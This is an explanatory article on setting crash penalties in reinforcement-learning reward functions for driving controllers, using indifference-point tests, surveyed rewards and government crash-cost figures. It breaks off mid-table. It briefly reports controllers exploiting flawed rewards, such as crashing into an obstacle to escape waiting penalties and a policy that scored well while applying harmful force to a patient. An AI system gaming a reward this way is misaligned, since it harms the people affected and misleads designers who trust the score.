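# Setting Reward Penalties for Crashes and Other Rare Catastrophic Failures from Economic Losses

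## What a crash penalty does in a learned controller

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by letting it act, scoring the results, and adjusting it to raise the score. Researchers have used it to train software that drives cars in simulation, and have applied it to power grids, aircraft and medical treatment. Disasters are possible in all of these fields, so the designer has to set a crash penalty, the negative reward the controller receives when a crash or comparable failure occurs. The size of this penalty largely determines how much risk the trained controller takes to do its job.

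There is no agreed way to choose a crash penalty. Self-driving car researchers have mostly picked a round number and adjusted it until training went well. The alternative is to calculate the penalty from the economic losses due to repairs, medical care and deaths in crashes.

### One trip across an intersection

In 2018, Isele and colleagues trained a controller to turn a simulated car left across traffic. At each time step, a fifth of a second long, the controller receives a description of the situation, called the *state*, which covers roughly where the car is, how fast it is going and what is around it. The controller then selects an *action*, such as braking. Training changes the *policy*, which is the rule that links states to actions (strictly, to probabilities of actions). After every step, the reward function produces a number, the *reward*. Isele's team set it at −0.01 for each step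 that passes, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the far side.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards over one trip. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) calculated some typical returns in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*. A clean crossing in four seconds takes 20 steps and returns 0.8. A car that crashes halfway gets −10.1, and one that sits at the line until the 20-second limit gets −1.

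A single trip is weak evidence of how good a policy is, because the same policy may cross safely a hundred times and then crash. Training therefore aims to maximize the *expected return*, which is the average return over all the trips the policy might produce, each weighted by its probability. If a policy crosses safely in four seconds on 99 trips out of 100 and crashes on the other, its expected return is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × (−10.1), or about 0.69.

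Most implementations also apply a *discount factor*, γ, set a little below 1, which multiplies a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^t. Knox and colleagues regard the undiscounted sum as the right measure for tasks with a definite end, and explain the discount as an aid to training deep neural networks. Discounting can shrink a crash penalty a great deal. Liang and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9 with ten steps a second in their driving system, CIRL, so the penalty for a collision five seconds ahead is reduced to about half a percent of its stated size.

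### Why the number means nothing alone

Suppose a more patient policy takes eight seconds to cross and crashes on one trip in 1,000. Both policies are hypothetical, but the rewards are Isele's.

| Expected return | Rewards as published | Every reward × 10 | Crash penalty alone × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy, 1 crash in 100 | 0.69 | 6.9 | −0.21 |
| Patient policy, 1 crash in 1,000 | 0.59 | 5.9 | 0.50 |

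Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the fast policy ahead by the same proportion, so training that succeeds in maximising expected return still produces the fast policy. The scale can still affect how smoothly a particular algorithm learns. Multiplying only the crash penalty puts the patient policy ahead once the penalty exceeds about 21. Below that, the seconds saved outweigh the extra crashes. Reward functions that are not multiples of each other can also favour the same policy, and *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) notes that countless reward functions can lead to the same best behaviour.

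Comparing two published penalties therefore requires looking at the other rewards in each system. CIRL's penalty for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian is 100, while Isele's collision penalty is 10. But CIRL also rewards the car with its speed in kilometres per hour at every step. At 60 km/h and ten steps a second, that adds up to 600 a second, so the collision penalty cancels the reward from a sixth of a second of driving. Isele's penalty cancels the return from more than twelve clean four-second crossings.

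The effect of a crash penalty also depends on whether a crash ends the run. In most driving research it does, and the car loses any reward it would have received later. But if the rest of the run would have brought only penalties, ending it early is an advantage. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car stuck behind a stationary obstacle under a reward function that penalizes waiting. If the wait is long enough, the car gets a higher return by driving into the obstacle.

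### True reward and shaping reward

The collision and arrival terms in Isele's function are *true reward*, because they measure things that people care about. Many reward functions also contain *shaping reward*, which the designer adds to make learning easier rather than to measure a wanted outcome. The usual driving example is a penalty for drifting from the centre of the lane. Staying centred is not the purpose of a trip, but a small correction at every step gives a controller more to learn from than a single number at the end. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines both kinds, with a success reward and a crash penalty at the end of the run and a lane-offset penalty throughout.

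Training maximises the total reward, including terms meant only as hints, which can make the driving worse. Jaritz and colleagues trained a car for a racing game and reported that it kept to the middle of the track even where that was not the best line, because their reward function favoured it. Another team penalised lane changes, which discourages a car from moving over when a pedestrian behaves unpredictably.

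A true reward, such as a charge for fuel, can also discourage the hard acceleration that might avoid a collision. But Knox and colleagues argue that fuel is a real cost, so trading it against other real costs can leave people better off, and that with correct weights the cost of a collision would far outweigh the cost of the petrol. With a shaping reward for lane-centring, gains can come at the expense of everything people wanted from the trip. Shaping reward can be added in ways that are mathematically guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged. Of the 19 driving papers in their survey, 13 clearly contained shaping reward. Knox and colleagues examined eight of those closely, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed such a guarantee.

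### Why nobody can look the number up

Unlike a board game, driving has no built-in score. Knox and colleagues identify four difficulties in writing one, the first being the number of things that matter: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside the car. Each needs a measure, and even simple measures can be misleading. If progress is the fraction of the route covered, a taxi that always drops its passenger halfway does as well as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Breaking the law can lead to fines, hours lost to police and courts, and perhaps time in prison, and there is no obvious way to weigh these against each other.

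Many groups also have a stake, including passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and residents along the route. The weight each deserves may depend on the region or the company running the car.

There is also no accepted test for whether one reward function is better than another. Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well a reward function fits the interests of the people it affects; in their experience, designers train a policy, watch it and judge by eye. Since then, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) has proposed a metric that compares a person's preferences between sets of trips with the preferences the reward function implies, though it notes that the result is only as reliable as the preferences people state. Abouelazm and colleagues looked for a full validation framework for driving rewards but found only the manual checks that Knox and colleagues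 had proposed. One of those checks is to find the crash rate at which a reward function values driving and staying parked equally.

The last difficulty is that designers tend to add hints to the reward without checking what else those hints change. They add them because much of what matters about a drive is known only when it ends, which makes it hard to tell which of several thousand actions deserves the credit or blame.

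### Tuning until the car drives

Eight of the teams in the survey told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote down a weighted sum, trained a controller, watched how it behaved, and changed the weights or the terms until they were satisfied with the result.

Early in training the car drives badly, so a large crash penalty makes standing still the best policy within reach, and the car stays parked. The designer then lowers the penalty until the car moves. The resulting penalty reflects how well one algorithm drove after a certain amount of training on a certain set of simulated roads. As the driving improves, the penalty would generally have to rise to have the same effect, even though a crash is as bad as before. Knox and colleagues also suspect that designers usually train the final controller for longer than the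 trial versions, which takes it outside the conditions the penalty was tuned for. They see no harm in tuning a separately defined shaping reward, or in changing the true reward when the designer learns from a trial run that the original idea of the task was wrong.

The same pressure affects other parts of the failure rule. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) trains a robot arm to reach a goal among pillars. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the attempt, and the version without the paper's safety aid collapsed to a 100% collision rate. The researchers therefore let the arm pass through the pillars at a penalty of 0.2 per step. This was a sensible way to compare two methods, and they explain why they did it, but the penalty is unrelated to what hitting a pillar would cost.

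In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues tested how well a tuned reward function carries over to other settings. They used a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. They generated 5,196 candidate reward functions and trained agents under different discount factors, learning rates and algorithms. Some candidates did well in one setting and badly in another, and the rankings of candidates were largely uncorrelated across the experiments.

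They then asked 30 expert practitioners to train the best agent they could in the same world. Of these, 68% fitted their reward function too closely to their own choice of algorithm or settings, and 53% wrote one whose best policy did not perform the task. The experts tended to rate each situation by how good it looked, whereas the algorithm adds rewards up over time. The world was a grid with food and water and had no crashes, but a designer could make the same mistake with a driving reward by deciding that a crash is much worse than a moment of slow driving and forgetting that the speed term is added ten times a second.

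Language models now do some of this tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes reward code and revises it based on how the trained policy performs. Later revisions mainly adjust coefficients. Good scores did not guarantee good behaviour. One policy for scratching an itch scored well on the benchmark, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than three kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

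### Penalties since the survey

In the driving papers that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed in 2024, the simplest form of safety reward, and a very common one, was a hand-set constant penalty for any collision and zero otherwise. A scrape at parking speed then gets the same penalty as running someone over. They also found the constant hard to interpret, since its effect depends on the size of the other reward terms. Some teams vary the penalty with what the car hits. Others base it on the speed at impact or on the damage the simulator computes, which would be very hard to calculate on a real road. One formula adds 0.5 to the square of the speed and multiplies the result by a constant. With the constant of 1,000 that its inventors chose, the penalty is 1,500 for a collision at one metre per second and 100,500 at ten metres per second.

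*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khan Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The collision penalty was among the most frequent reward terms, and a collision also commonly ended the run. The review's definition of the penalty covers any collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or object and does not distinguish by severity.

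Individual papers show how wide the choice remains:

- *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives +25 for arrival, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Leaving the road also costs 15.
- *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) assigns −5 to a 3.2-second stretch of driving that contains any collision, or any excursion of more than half a metre outside the drivable area.
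- *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trains two baseline controllers for comparison, one with a collision coefficient of 0.5 and the other with 3.0.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026) draws the collision coefficient at random between 0 and 1, along with most of the other coefficients, to produce a varied population of simulated drivers. Arbitrary values are fine for that purpose, but the coefficient used for a controller meant for public roads needs a justification.

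### Putting every outcome in money

Knox and colleagues suggest measuring every outcome in a currency, so that the terms add up directly and nobody has to invent weights. The return of a trip would then be the change it causes in expected net profit across everyone with a stake in it, including the effects of fuel, delay, repairs and injuries. Reinforcement learning already works this way where money is the explicit goal, as in stock trading and tax collection, but they knew of no driving controller trained on such a measure. For outcomes without a market price, they would use what people are willing to pay. Government agencies already do this for deaths through the value of a statistical life, which is derived from what people pay for small reductions in risk. The proposal would also count fuel and other running costs, which Abouelazm and colleagues found that driving rewards consistently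 overlook.

A penalty based on economic losses is attractive because it doesn't depend on how training turns out. If the car learns to stay still to avoid crashing, the designer has to improve the driving or the training method, and can't justify lowering the penalty. But someone still has to estimate the losses and decide whose losses to count.

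## How much risk a given penalty accepts

Without training an agent, a designer can work out how many crashes a reward function tolerates. Knox and colleagues devised two tests that need only the returns of three imaginary trips. On the first trip, a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. On the second it stays parked, and on the third it arrives safely.

### Crashing halfway or staying parked

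The first test is whether a parked car gets a higher return than one that crashes. It should, because almost anyone would rather leave a car parked than send it on a trip certain to end in a collision. The designer adds up the rewards for half a trip of good driving, subtracts the crash penalty, and compares the result with the return for standing still until time runs out.

CIRL, which rewards the car for its speed at every step, fails this test. At 60 km/h, the car earns 18,000 over the first half of a one-kilometre trip. If it then crashes, the collision subtracts 100, and Knox and colleagues assume that the car also spends a second in the opposite lane, which subtracts another 1,000. The trip therefore scores 16,900, while a parked car scores 0. The collision penalty would have to exceed 17,000 for this trip to score below 0. On the same assumptions, a crash scores worse than parking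 only if it happens within about the first 31 metres.

Penalties for standing still can have the same effect. In a 2020 system by Wang and colleagues, the penalty for running out of time is 50, the same as for a collision, and the car also loses reward every second it is below its desired speed. The parked car ends up with a total reward of about −3,711, compared with about 175 for the car that crashes halfway.

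A car trained on such a function won't necessarily seek out collisions, because arriving safely still has the highest return. In CIRL, a safe arrival returns 36,000, more than twice as much as the crash. But if crashing halfway returns more than parking, then parking would never be the better policy, however high the crash rate.

### The crash rate at which parking is just as good

If a reward function passes the first test, it has an *indifference point*, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. The idea comes from the utility theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Given a bad, a middling and a good outcome, there is some gamble between the bad and the good that is worth exactly as much as the middling one for certain. Here the gamble is setting off, and the certain outcome is staying parked. If *p* is the probability of arriving safely and *G* is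 the return, the indifference point is where

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Rearranging gives the number of safe trips per crash:

p / (1 − p) = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(parked)]

The top of the fraction is how much worse a crash is than parking, and the bottom is how much better a safe trip is than parking. To turn this into a distance, Knox and colleagues add half a trip for the one that ended in the crash:

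km per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length in km

Suppose a safe 10 km trip returns +1, a crash −100 and parking 0. Driving and parking then have the same expected return when the probability of a safe trip, *p*, is 100/101, which means 100 safe trips for each crash. If the crashed trip counts as half a trip, the car covers 100.5 × 10 = 1,005 km per collision. A policy that crashes more often than that does worse than leaving the car parked.

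A designer can also use the formula to find the penalty for a chosen level of risk. For driving to be worthwhile only above 800,000 km per collision, the crash has to return about −80,000, 800 times the original penalty. The target is a round number, about a fifth further than American drivers in their sixties go between police-reported crashes.

If the reward for arriving is the same whatever the distance, the indifference point is a crash rate per trip. The same three returns make one crash in 101 trips acceptable whether the trip is 1 km or 100 km long, which works out to one crash per 100.5 km on the short trips and one per 10,050 km on the long ones. A designer who trains on short routes and then uses the same rewards on long ones therefore lowers the accepted risk per kilometre, even though the penalty hasn't changed.

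### Nine reward functions from the survey

Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning venues and some from respected venues that specialise in driving. They picked ten arbitrarily for close study. Only one of the ten fully described its task, so they worked out the details mostly by writing to the researchers. They could test nine of the ten, because a collision appeared to be impossible in the other.

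Seven of the nine reward functions gave the halfway crash a higher return than the parked car. One of the seven was for the racing game used by Jaritz and colleagues, which Knox's team says should not be held to the standards of real roads. The two that passed the first test were for Isele's left turn and LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system by Cai and colleagues for driving through crowds.

| | Isele and colleagues (2018) | LeTS-Drive (2019) |
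|---|---|---|
| Assumed trip length | 20 m | 40 m |
| Return for a halfway crash | −10.1 | about −2,342 |
| Return for staying parked | −1 | −120 |
| Return for arriving safely | 0.8 | −31.4 |
| Safe trips per crash at the indifference point | 5 | 25 |
| Distance per collision | 0.11 km | 1.02 km |

The crash return for LeTS-Drive is −2,342, recalculated from its reward formula. This value fits the success probability of 0.9617 given in the survey's appendix, while the −515.71 printed a few lines earlier does not.

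LeTS-Drive uses the penalty that grows with the square of the speed and starts at 500 even for the gentlest contact. A crash penalty in the thousands still accepts a crash about every kilometre. The trips are only 40 metres long, and the car loses 0.1 for every tenth of a second that it hasn't arrived. Standing still for the full two minutes brings a penalty of 120, so the car has a good deal to gain by setting off.

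The accepted risk therefore also depends on the time limit. Isele's team also trained on intersections where the car's view was blocked, with a limit of 60 seconds instead of 20. If a safe crossing still takes four seconds, waiting out the longer limit returns −3, and the indifference point falls to fewer than two safe crossings per crash. So the reward function allows more crashes at the intersections where the car can see less. Knox and colleagues suspect that most of these limits were meant to make training practical, not to be part of the task, but the limit still determines the return from staying parked.

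These results depend on assumptions about speeds and routes. Where a paper did not give enough information to estimate the trip length, Knox's team assumed one kilometre. They also assumed that the car's driving was close to optimal under the reward function. They invite readers to try other assumptions and expect the overall picture to stay the same. That seems right for the seven failures, since the crash scored at least 500 points more than parking in every case. However, the evidence covers only nine functions, all published between 2017 and 2020. The team did not calculate returns for the nine papers outside the close study, but looking through them suggested a similar proportion of failures.

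### Comparison with human drivers

Knox and colleagues compared one crash per kilometre with the crash rates of American drivers. Society lets 16- and 17-year-olds drive and forbids driving drunk, so its indifference point should lie between the crash rate of a sober teenager and that of a drunk one. The strictest of the nine reward functions, LeTS-Drive, would by their estimate accept a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

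The figures for sober drivers come from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017), which covers 2014 and 2015. Drivers aged 16 and 17 were involved in 1,432 crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 112,000 km. Drivers in their fifties, whom Knox's team used as the safest group, were involved in one about every 511,000 km, but drivers in their sixties had a lower rate, with one about every 668,000 km.

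These figures leave out scrapes that nobody reports to the police, while a simulator may count any contact. They also count every driver involved, regardless of fault. A comparable human figure would probably be well below 112,000 km.

The estimate for drunk teenagers is rougher still. Knox's team multiplied the teenage crash rate by 37, a figure from research by Peck and colleagues on drivers with a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08%. The journal version of that research, *The relationship between blood alcohol concentration (BAC), age, and crash risk* (2008), reanalyses data from only two cities, Long Beach and Fort Lauderdale. It also warns that drivers under 21 who choose to drink and drive are probably already risk-takers, so alcohol may not explain all the difference. Other research gives a wide range of multipliers. Zador, Krawchuk and Voas (2000) estimated that the relative risk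 of a fatal single-vehicle crash injury at around 0.09% alcohol was 11.4 for drivers aged 35 and over and 51.9 for men aged 16 to 20.

The comparison puts LeTS-Drive at 2,000 times as lenient as the drunk teenager, but dividing 112,000 km by 37 gives the teenager about 3,000 km per crash, which would make the ratio nearly 3,000. Using 51.9 instead of 37 lowers the ratio to about 2,100. Police would have to miss more than 99.9% of crashes to close a gap of this size, so the conclusion doesn't depend on exact human figures.

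### Three more recent rewards

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025), quoted earlier under its other title, *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, gives +25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If only these terms count and parking is worth 0, driving breaks even when the car arrives on two trips out of seven and hits another vehicle on the other five. For pedestrians, the break-even point is three safe trips in eight. At these points, the car travels 0.9 trip lengths per vehicle collision and 1.1 per pedestrian collision. Requiring 800,000 km per collision on one-kilometre trips would take a penalty of about 20 million.

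This calculation leaves out the rewards the car collects on the way, and including them makes the result worse. A car earns 0.7 per planned time step at its desired speed and nothing when stationary. Fifteen steps at the desired speed earn more than the penalty for hitting a vehicle takes away, and 22 earn more than the penalty for hitting a pedestrian. If a planned step lasts a tenth of a second, as the simulator's own steps do, about two seconds of smooth driving before the crash would make this function fail the first test.

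The two tests also use only the reward, whereas most of Li and Okhrin's controllers have a separate cost for risk, which multiplies the probability of a collision by the severity of the harm. These controllers train under a limit on how much of this cost they can accumulate, so the tests are of little use for judging them. The tests do apply to what Li and Okhrin call the standard mode, which was trained on the reward alone. On 75 traffic scenarios held out from training, the standard mode had an average risk score of 0.398 for other road users, against 0.071 for the full method under its strictest limit. It also crashed in two of the four scenarios that the paper describes in detail. The risk score isn't a crash rate, but the ordering is what one would expect from a reward this lenient.

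*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) trains a car to cross intersections with a reward of +100 for arriving and −50 for a collision. Under those two terms alone, a car that crashed twice for every safe arrival would earn a total reward of zero. The reward also has other terms, including a penalty that grows with the square of the distance to the destination, which a parked car would keep incurring.

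In the self-play simulation by Sisask et al., a car receives a reward of 0.25 for each waypoint it reaches and a penalty of *C* × (1 + 0.1*v*) for hitting another vehicle, where *v* is the speed in metres per second and *C* is a randomly drawn coefficient. Even with *C* at its maximum of 1, the penalty for a collision at 10 m/s is 2, which equals the reward for eight waypoints. Ignoring the small terms for comfort and alignment, a car that reaches nine waypoints and then crashes at that speed scores higher than one that never moves.

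### Setting off and slowing down

The indifference point concerns a single decision, whether to operate at all. Once the car is moving, it faces a different one many times a minute, such as whether to wait for a bigger gap in the traffic or to slow down near a parked van. Each of these costs a little time and removes a little risk. The reward function sets the exchange rate:

seconds of delay worth accepting to prevent one crash = [G(success) − G(crash)] / cost of one second

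In Isele's function, a crash returns 10.9 less than a safe crossing, and each second subtracts 0.05. Preventing one crash therefore offsets 218 seconds of delay, added up over all trips. Reducing the probability of a crash on one crossing by one percentage point offsets 2.2 seconds. The patient policy scored lower than the fast one under Isele's published rewards because it took four seconds longer and reduced the crash probability by only 0.9 points. The same calculation for LeTS-Drive gives about 39 minutes of delay per crash prevented.

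A reward function can do badly on one of these decisions and well on the other. CIRL is the clearest example. It rewards speed at every step, and speed multiplied by time is distance, so a one-kilometre trip returns 36,000 at either 60 or 30 km/h. As long as the car averages at least 10 km/h, and so doesn't run out of time, slowing down doesn't lower the return and is worthwhile if it reduces risk at all. Yet the same function gives a halfway crash a far higher return than staying parked. Slowing down leaves the return unchanged only if there is no discounting. Under the steep discount that Liang's team used in training, the car gains far more from speed now than from distance covered several seconds later.

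Raising the crash penalty makes a reward function stricter on both decisions. In the 10 km example, suppose each extra minute on the road reduces the reward by 0.01. For a car that crashes only once in 8 million km, the last column below shows how much longer each trip could take to eliminate the remaining crash risk without lowering the expected reward.

| Crash penalty | Distance per collision at the indifference point | Delay worth accepting to prevent one crash | Extra time per trip for a car that crashes every 8 million km |
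|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,005 km | 7 days | 0.8 seconds |
| 80,000 | 800,000 km | 15 years | 10 minutes |

With the larger crash penalty, the car sets off only if it is safer than almost any human driver. But even a car ten times safer than that would double the length of a ten-minute trip to eliminate its remaining risk, and passengers might well object. The designer can fix this by raising the penalty for time. If each extra minute reduced the reward by 0.1, the car would accept only one extra minute, and the indifference point would stay where it was. Lowering the crash penalty would also reduce the delay, but it would let more dangerous cars onto the road. A sensible crash penalty therefore depends on sensible values for the trip and the passengers' time, which are easier to set when all three are in money.

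The indifference point is also only an upper limit on accepted risk. If training finds the best policy and staying parked is an option, the car won't crash more often than the indifference point allows. It may crash far less often if safer driving takes little extra time. A function that fails the first test sets no such limit, though its best policy may still be careful.

### The car that stays parked

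The usual objection to a strict penalty is that a car that still drives badly earns the most reward by staying parked. Designers lower the penalty during tuning for this reason. A parked car gains no more driving experience, so it never learns to drive well enough to earn more reward than it gets by parking. Staying parked is a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists.

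In the 10 km example, with a penalty of 80,000, a car that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of about −8,000. A hundredfold improvement, to one crash in a thousand trips, raises the return to about −79, which is still worse than parking. Driving becomes better than parking only when the crash rate falls below about one in 80,000 trips.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) reports that collision penalties can lead simulated cars to freeze on the road instead of heading for their goals. Its remedy is to give the cars enough positive reward as well, especially early on, and to make sure they explore enough, for instance by using a setting that favours varied actions.

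Knox and colleagues accept that a car can get stuck staying parked, but they argue against fixing this with a lenient penalty. A car that drives badly should stay parked, they say, just as people sometimes refuse to drive in a storm. The true reward describes the task, which stays the same even while the learner is bad at it. They would rather start from a policy that can already drive reasonably well, or add shaping reward openly and rigorously. One option is to begin with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

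Some common fixes move the indifference point without the designer noticing. One is to add positive reward, such as a bigger bonus for arriving. In the 10 km example, raising the return of a safe trip from 1 to 10 while keeping the crash penalty at 100 cuts the distance per collision at the indifference point from 1,005 km to 105 km. Another fix is to penalize the car for time. *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a constant −0.1 in its reward at every step to prevent the car from standing still. If such a time penalty lowered the parked car's return to −1 in the 10 km example and left the other returns unchanged, the distance per collision would fall to 500 km. Both fixes may help training, but designers need to keep them separate from the true reward, or the finished controller will accept more collision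 risk than the crash penalty suggests.

The reply was still a proposal when Knox and colleagues made it. They wrote only that the problem could *potentially* be overcome, and they listed showing that a car can learn from a reward function that passes their tests as one task for future research. The objection therefore raises a serious problem for training, but it gives no reason to think a crash is less bad than the strict penalty implies.

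## Turning crash losses into a penalty

A crash penalty strict enough for real roads can't come from the training run, so it is natural to base it on the losses that crashes cause. The designer lists a trip's possible outcomes, prices each one, weights crashes by how badly they hurt people, converts the prices into rewards, and removes anything counted twice. Governments have already done much of the pricing to decide which road improvements to pay for.

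### Pricing the ordinary parts of a trip

A reward function that omits an outcome assigns it a value of zero. Knox and colleagues give the example of a function that rewards progress but does not account for the passengers, which would permit harsh acceleration and braking as long as the car arrived.

Some outcomes have market prices. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, uses $4.37 for a gallon of petrol and about 41 cents a mile for the other costs of running a car. Travel time has no market price, but people often pay to save it. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* values an hour at a percentage of hourly income that varies with the trip's purpose, mode and distance. The same department's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) puts an hour at $21.80 per person in 2024 dollars. Caltrans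 lists the same figure for local personal travel and $28.20 for travel between cities.

These values are per person, so the cost of a delay depends on how many people it affects. At the department's average of 1.52 people per vehicle, an hour's delay costs about $33. A driverless taxi on its way to a pick-up is empty, but a customer may be waiting for it, and federal guidance doubles the value of time spent waiting.

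The U.S. Department of Transportation (2024) even puts a price on discomfort. It puts the cost of an hour of standing on public transport at $19.40 more than that of an hour of sitting, and treats the nuisance of changing vehicles as equal to five minutes of travel. It bases such values on people's choices and on surveys. It gives no value for hard braking, but a designer could estimate one by the same methods.

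Official prices also change with the government. The 2024 guidance recommended a value for carbon dioxide emissions, and the department withdrew it in May 2025. Caltrans lists $48 a ton in California's own model and zero in the federal column. A designer who uses an official price list also adopts these decisions.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to reduce their own chance of dying this year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die that year. That total is the *value of a statistical life* (VSL). It prices small reductions in risk across many people, so it isn't the amount a person would accept in exchange for certain death.

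Economists estimate the VSL from decisions in which people trade money against danger. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* names two kinds, choosing a job and buying consumer products. In a wage study, researchers compare pay in more and less dangerous jobs, adjusting for differences such as education and industry. If workers earn $1,000 a year more for an extra one-in-10,000 annual chance of death, the implied VSL is $10 million. An older method valued a life by the earnings lost at death, so it gave a retired person's life almost no value.

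The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (2013) reviewed the research and set the value of a statistical life at $9.1 million for 2012. The figure has risen every year since. The department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose online table runs to 2025, gives $11.6 million for 2020, the number Knox and colleagues quoted, and $13.7 million for 2024. The current figure is $14.2 million, for analyses with a base year of 2025.

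The 56% rise since 2012 comes from a formula that tracks prices and real incomes, not from new evidence about how people value safety, so any error in the 2012 estimate remains. That error could be large. Under the 2013 guidance, analysts had to repeat their calculations with values of $5.2 million and $12.9 million. Raised by the same 56%, those would be roughly $8 million and $20 million. A designer should train, or at least test, a controller across a similar range.

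The 2013 guidance also warns against using a constant VSL for large risks. A person might pay $142 to avoid a one-in-100,000 risk of death but could not pay a thousand times as much to avoid a one-in-100 risk. A constant VSL suits ordinary car trips, where the chance of death is tiny, better than the last second before a crash, when one pedestrian may face an even chance of dying. Some people object to pricing deaths at all, but a controller that trades risk against time already applies some price, whether or not the designer chose it.

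### Injuries and the rest of the bill

Most crashes kill nobody, so a penalty based only on deaths misses much of the loss. The department values an injury at a fraction of the VSL that depends on its severity on a medical scale. The values below are those fractions of the 2024 VSL, and the last column divides each value by $21.80 an hour.

| Severity | Fraction of VSL | Value | Delay to one traveller with the same value |
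|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | $41,000 | 79 days |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $640,000 | 3.4 years |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.4 million | 7.5 years |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3.6 million | 19 years |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8.1 million | 43 years |
| Fatal | 1 | $13.7 million | 72 years |

These values cover lost health and life but leave out ambulances, hospital bills, repairs, court cases and traffic jams. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019* (Blincoe and colleagues, 2023), a report from the US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives two totals that include these losses. The *economic cost*, which covers goods, services and lost work, was $340 billion in 2019. The *comprehensive crash cost*, which also includes a money value for lost life and health, was about $1.37 trillion.

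The gap is widest for deaths, which have an average economic cost of $1.6 million each and a comprehensive cost of about $11.3 million. A designer who uses the economic cost sets the penalty for a death at about one-seventh of the full loss as measured in the report.

The 36,500 deaths that year account for about $410 billion, or 30%, of the comprehensive total. Injuries and damage make up the other 70%, so a controller's reward function that penalizes only deaths would leave out most of the cost of crashes.

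Designers also need to match the dollar value to the event in the simulator, because NHTSA and the department publish some values per injured person and others per crash. A fatal crash often injures other people, so the value for one death is too low for the average fatal crash. Police reports are also harder to use because officers record injuries on a cruder scale than doctors do.

### Estimating harm from the impact

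A driving simulator can usually measure how fast two objects collide, but not the injuries that result. Researchers have tried several ways of turning the impact into a penalty.

Porav and Newman (2019), in *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision*, used injury-risk curves, which estimate the chance of a given injury from the physics of a crash. Their curve for pedestrians comes from a study of 2,127 people in German accidents. If *v* is the impact speed in km/h, the estimated chance of death is

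P = 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09v))

For people inside a car, the risk is (Δv/71)^4, where Δv is the sudden change in the car's velocity in miles per hour. The penalty is the sum of these probabilities over everyone involved. Multiplying the pedestrian's probability by the VSL converts it to dollars, which Porav and Newman did not do.

Porav and Newman trained one controller on this penalty, which is based on injury curves, and another on a fixed penalty of 1 for each person in a collision. Both had to brake and steer in simulated emergencies, with 0.25 to 1.5 seconds left before impact. Both did better than a car that only braked in a straight line, and the one trained on the injury curves did best. Collision rates fell by up to 60%. However, they scored total injury with the same curves, which gave the controller trained on them an advantage. The other road users in the simulation also did not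 try to get out of the way.

Adding the two probabilities gives them equal weight, even though Porav and Newman present the curves as a way to avoid choosing weights. Equal weight is right only if the two outcomes are equally bad. Their paper describes the occupant curve first as the risk of severe injury and then as the risk of fatal injury. On the department's scale, a death is worth almost four times as much as a severe injury.

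*Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Cai and Hsu, 2021) describes a later version of LeTS-Drive that keeps the squared-speed collision penalty, 1,000 × (*v*² + 0.5). The car also receives a penalty of 4 for each time step it stands still, 4 for each lane change and 0.1 for each deceleration. The gentlest possible collision, with a penalty of 500, is therefore as bad as 125 lane changes, and a collision at the car's top speed of 6 m/s, with a penalty of 36,500, is as bad as 9,125.

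Squaring the speed makes physical sense because a moving car's energy grows with the square of its speed, but injury doesn't rise in strict proportion to energy. The table applies both rules to a pedestrian hit at speeds well above the limit in Cai and Hsu's simulation.

| Impact speed | Chance of death | Chance × $13.7 million | Relative to 30 km/h | Squared-speed penalty, relative to 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
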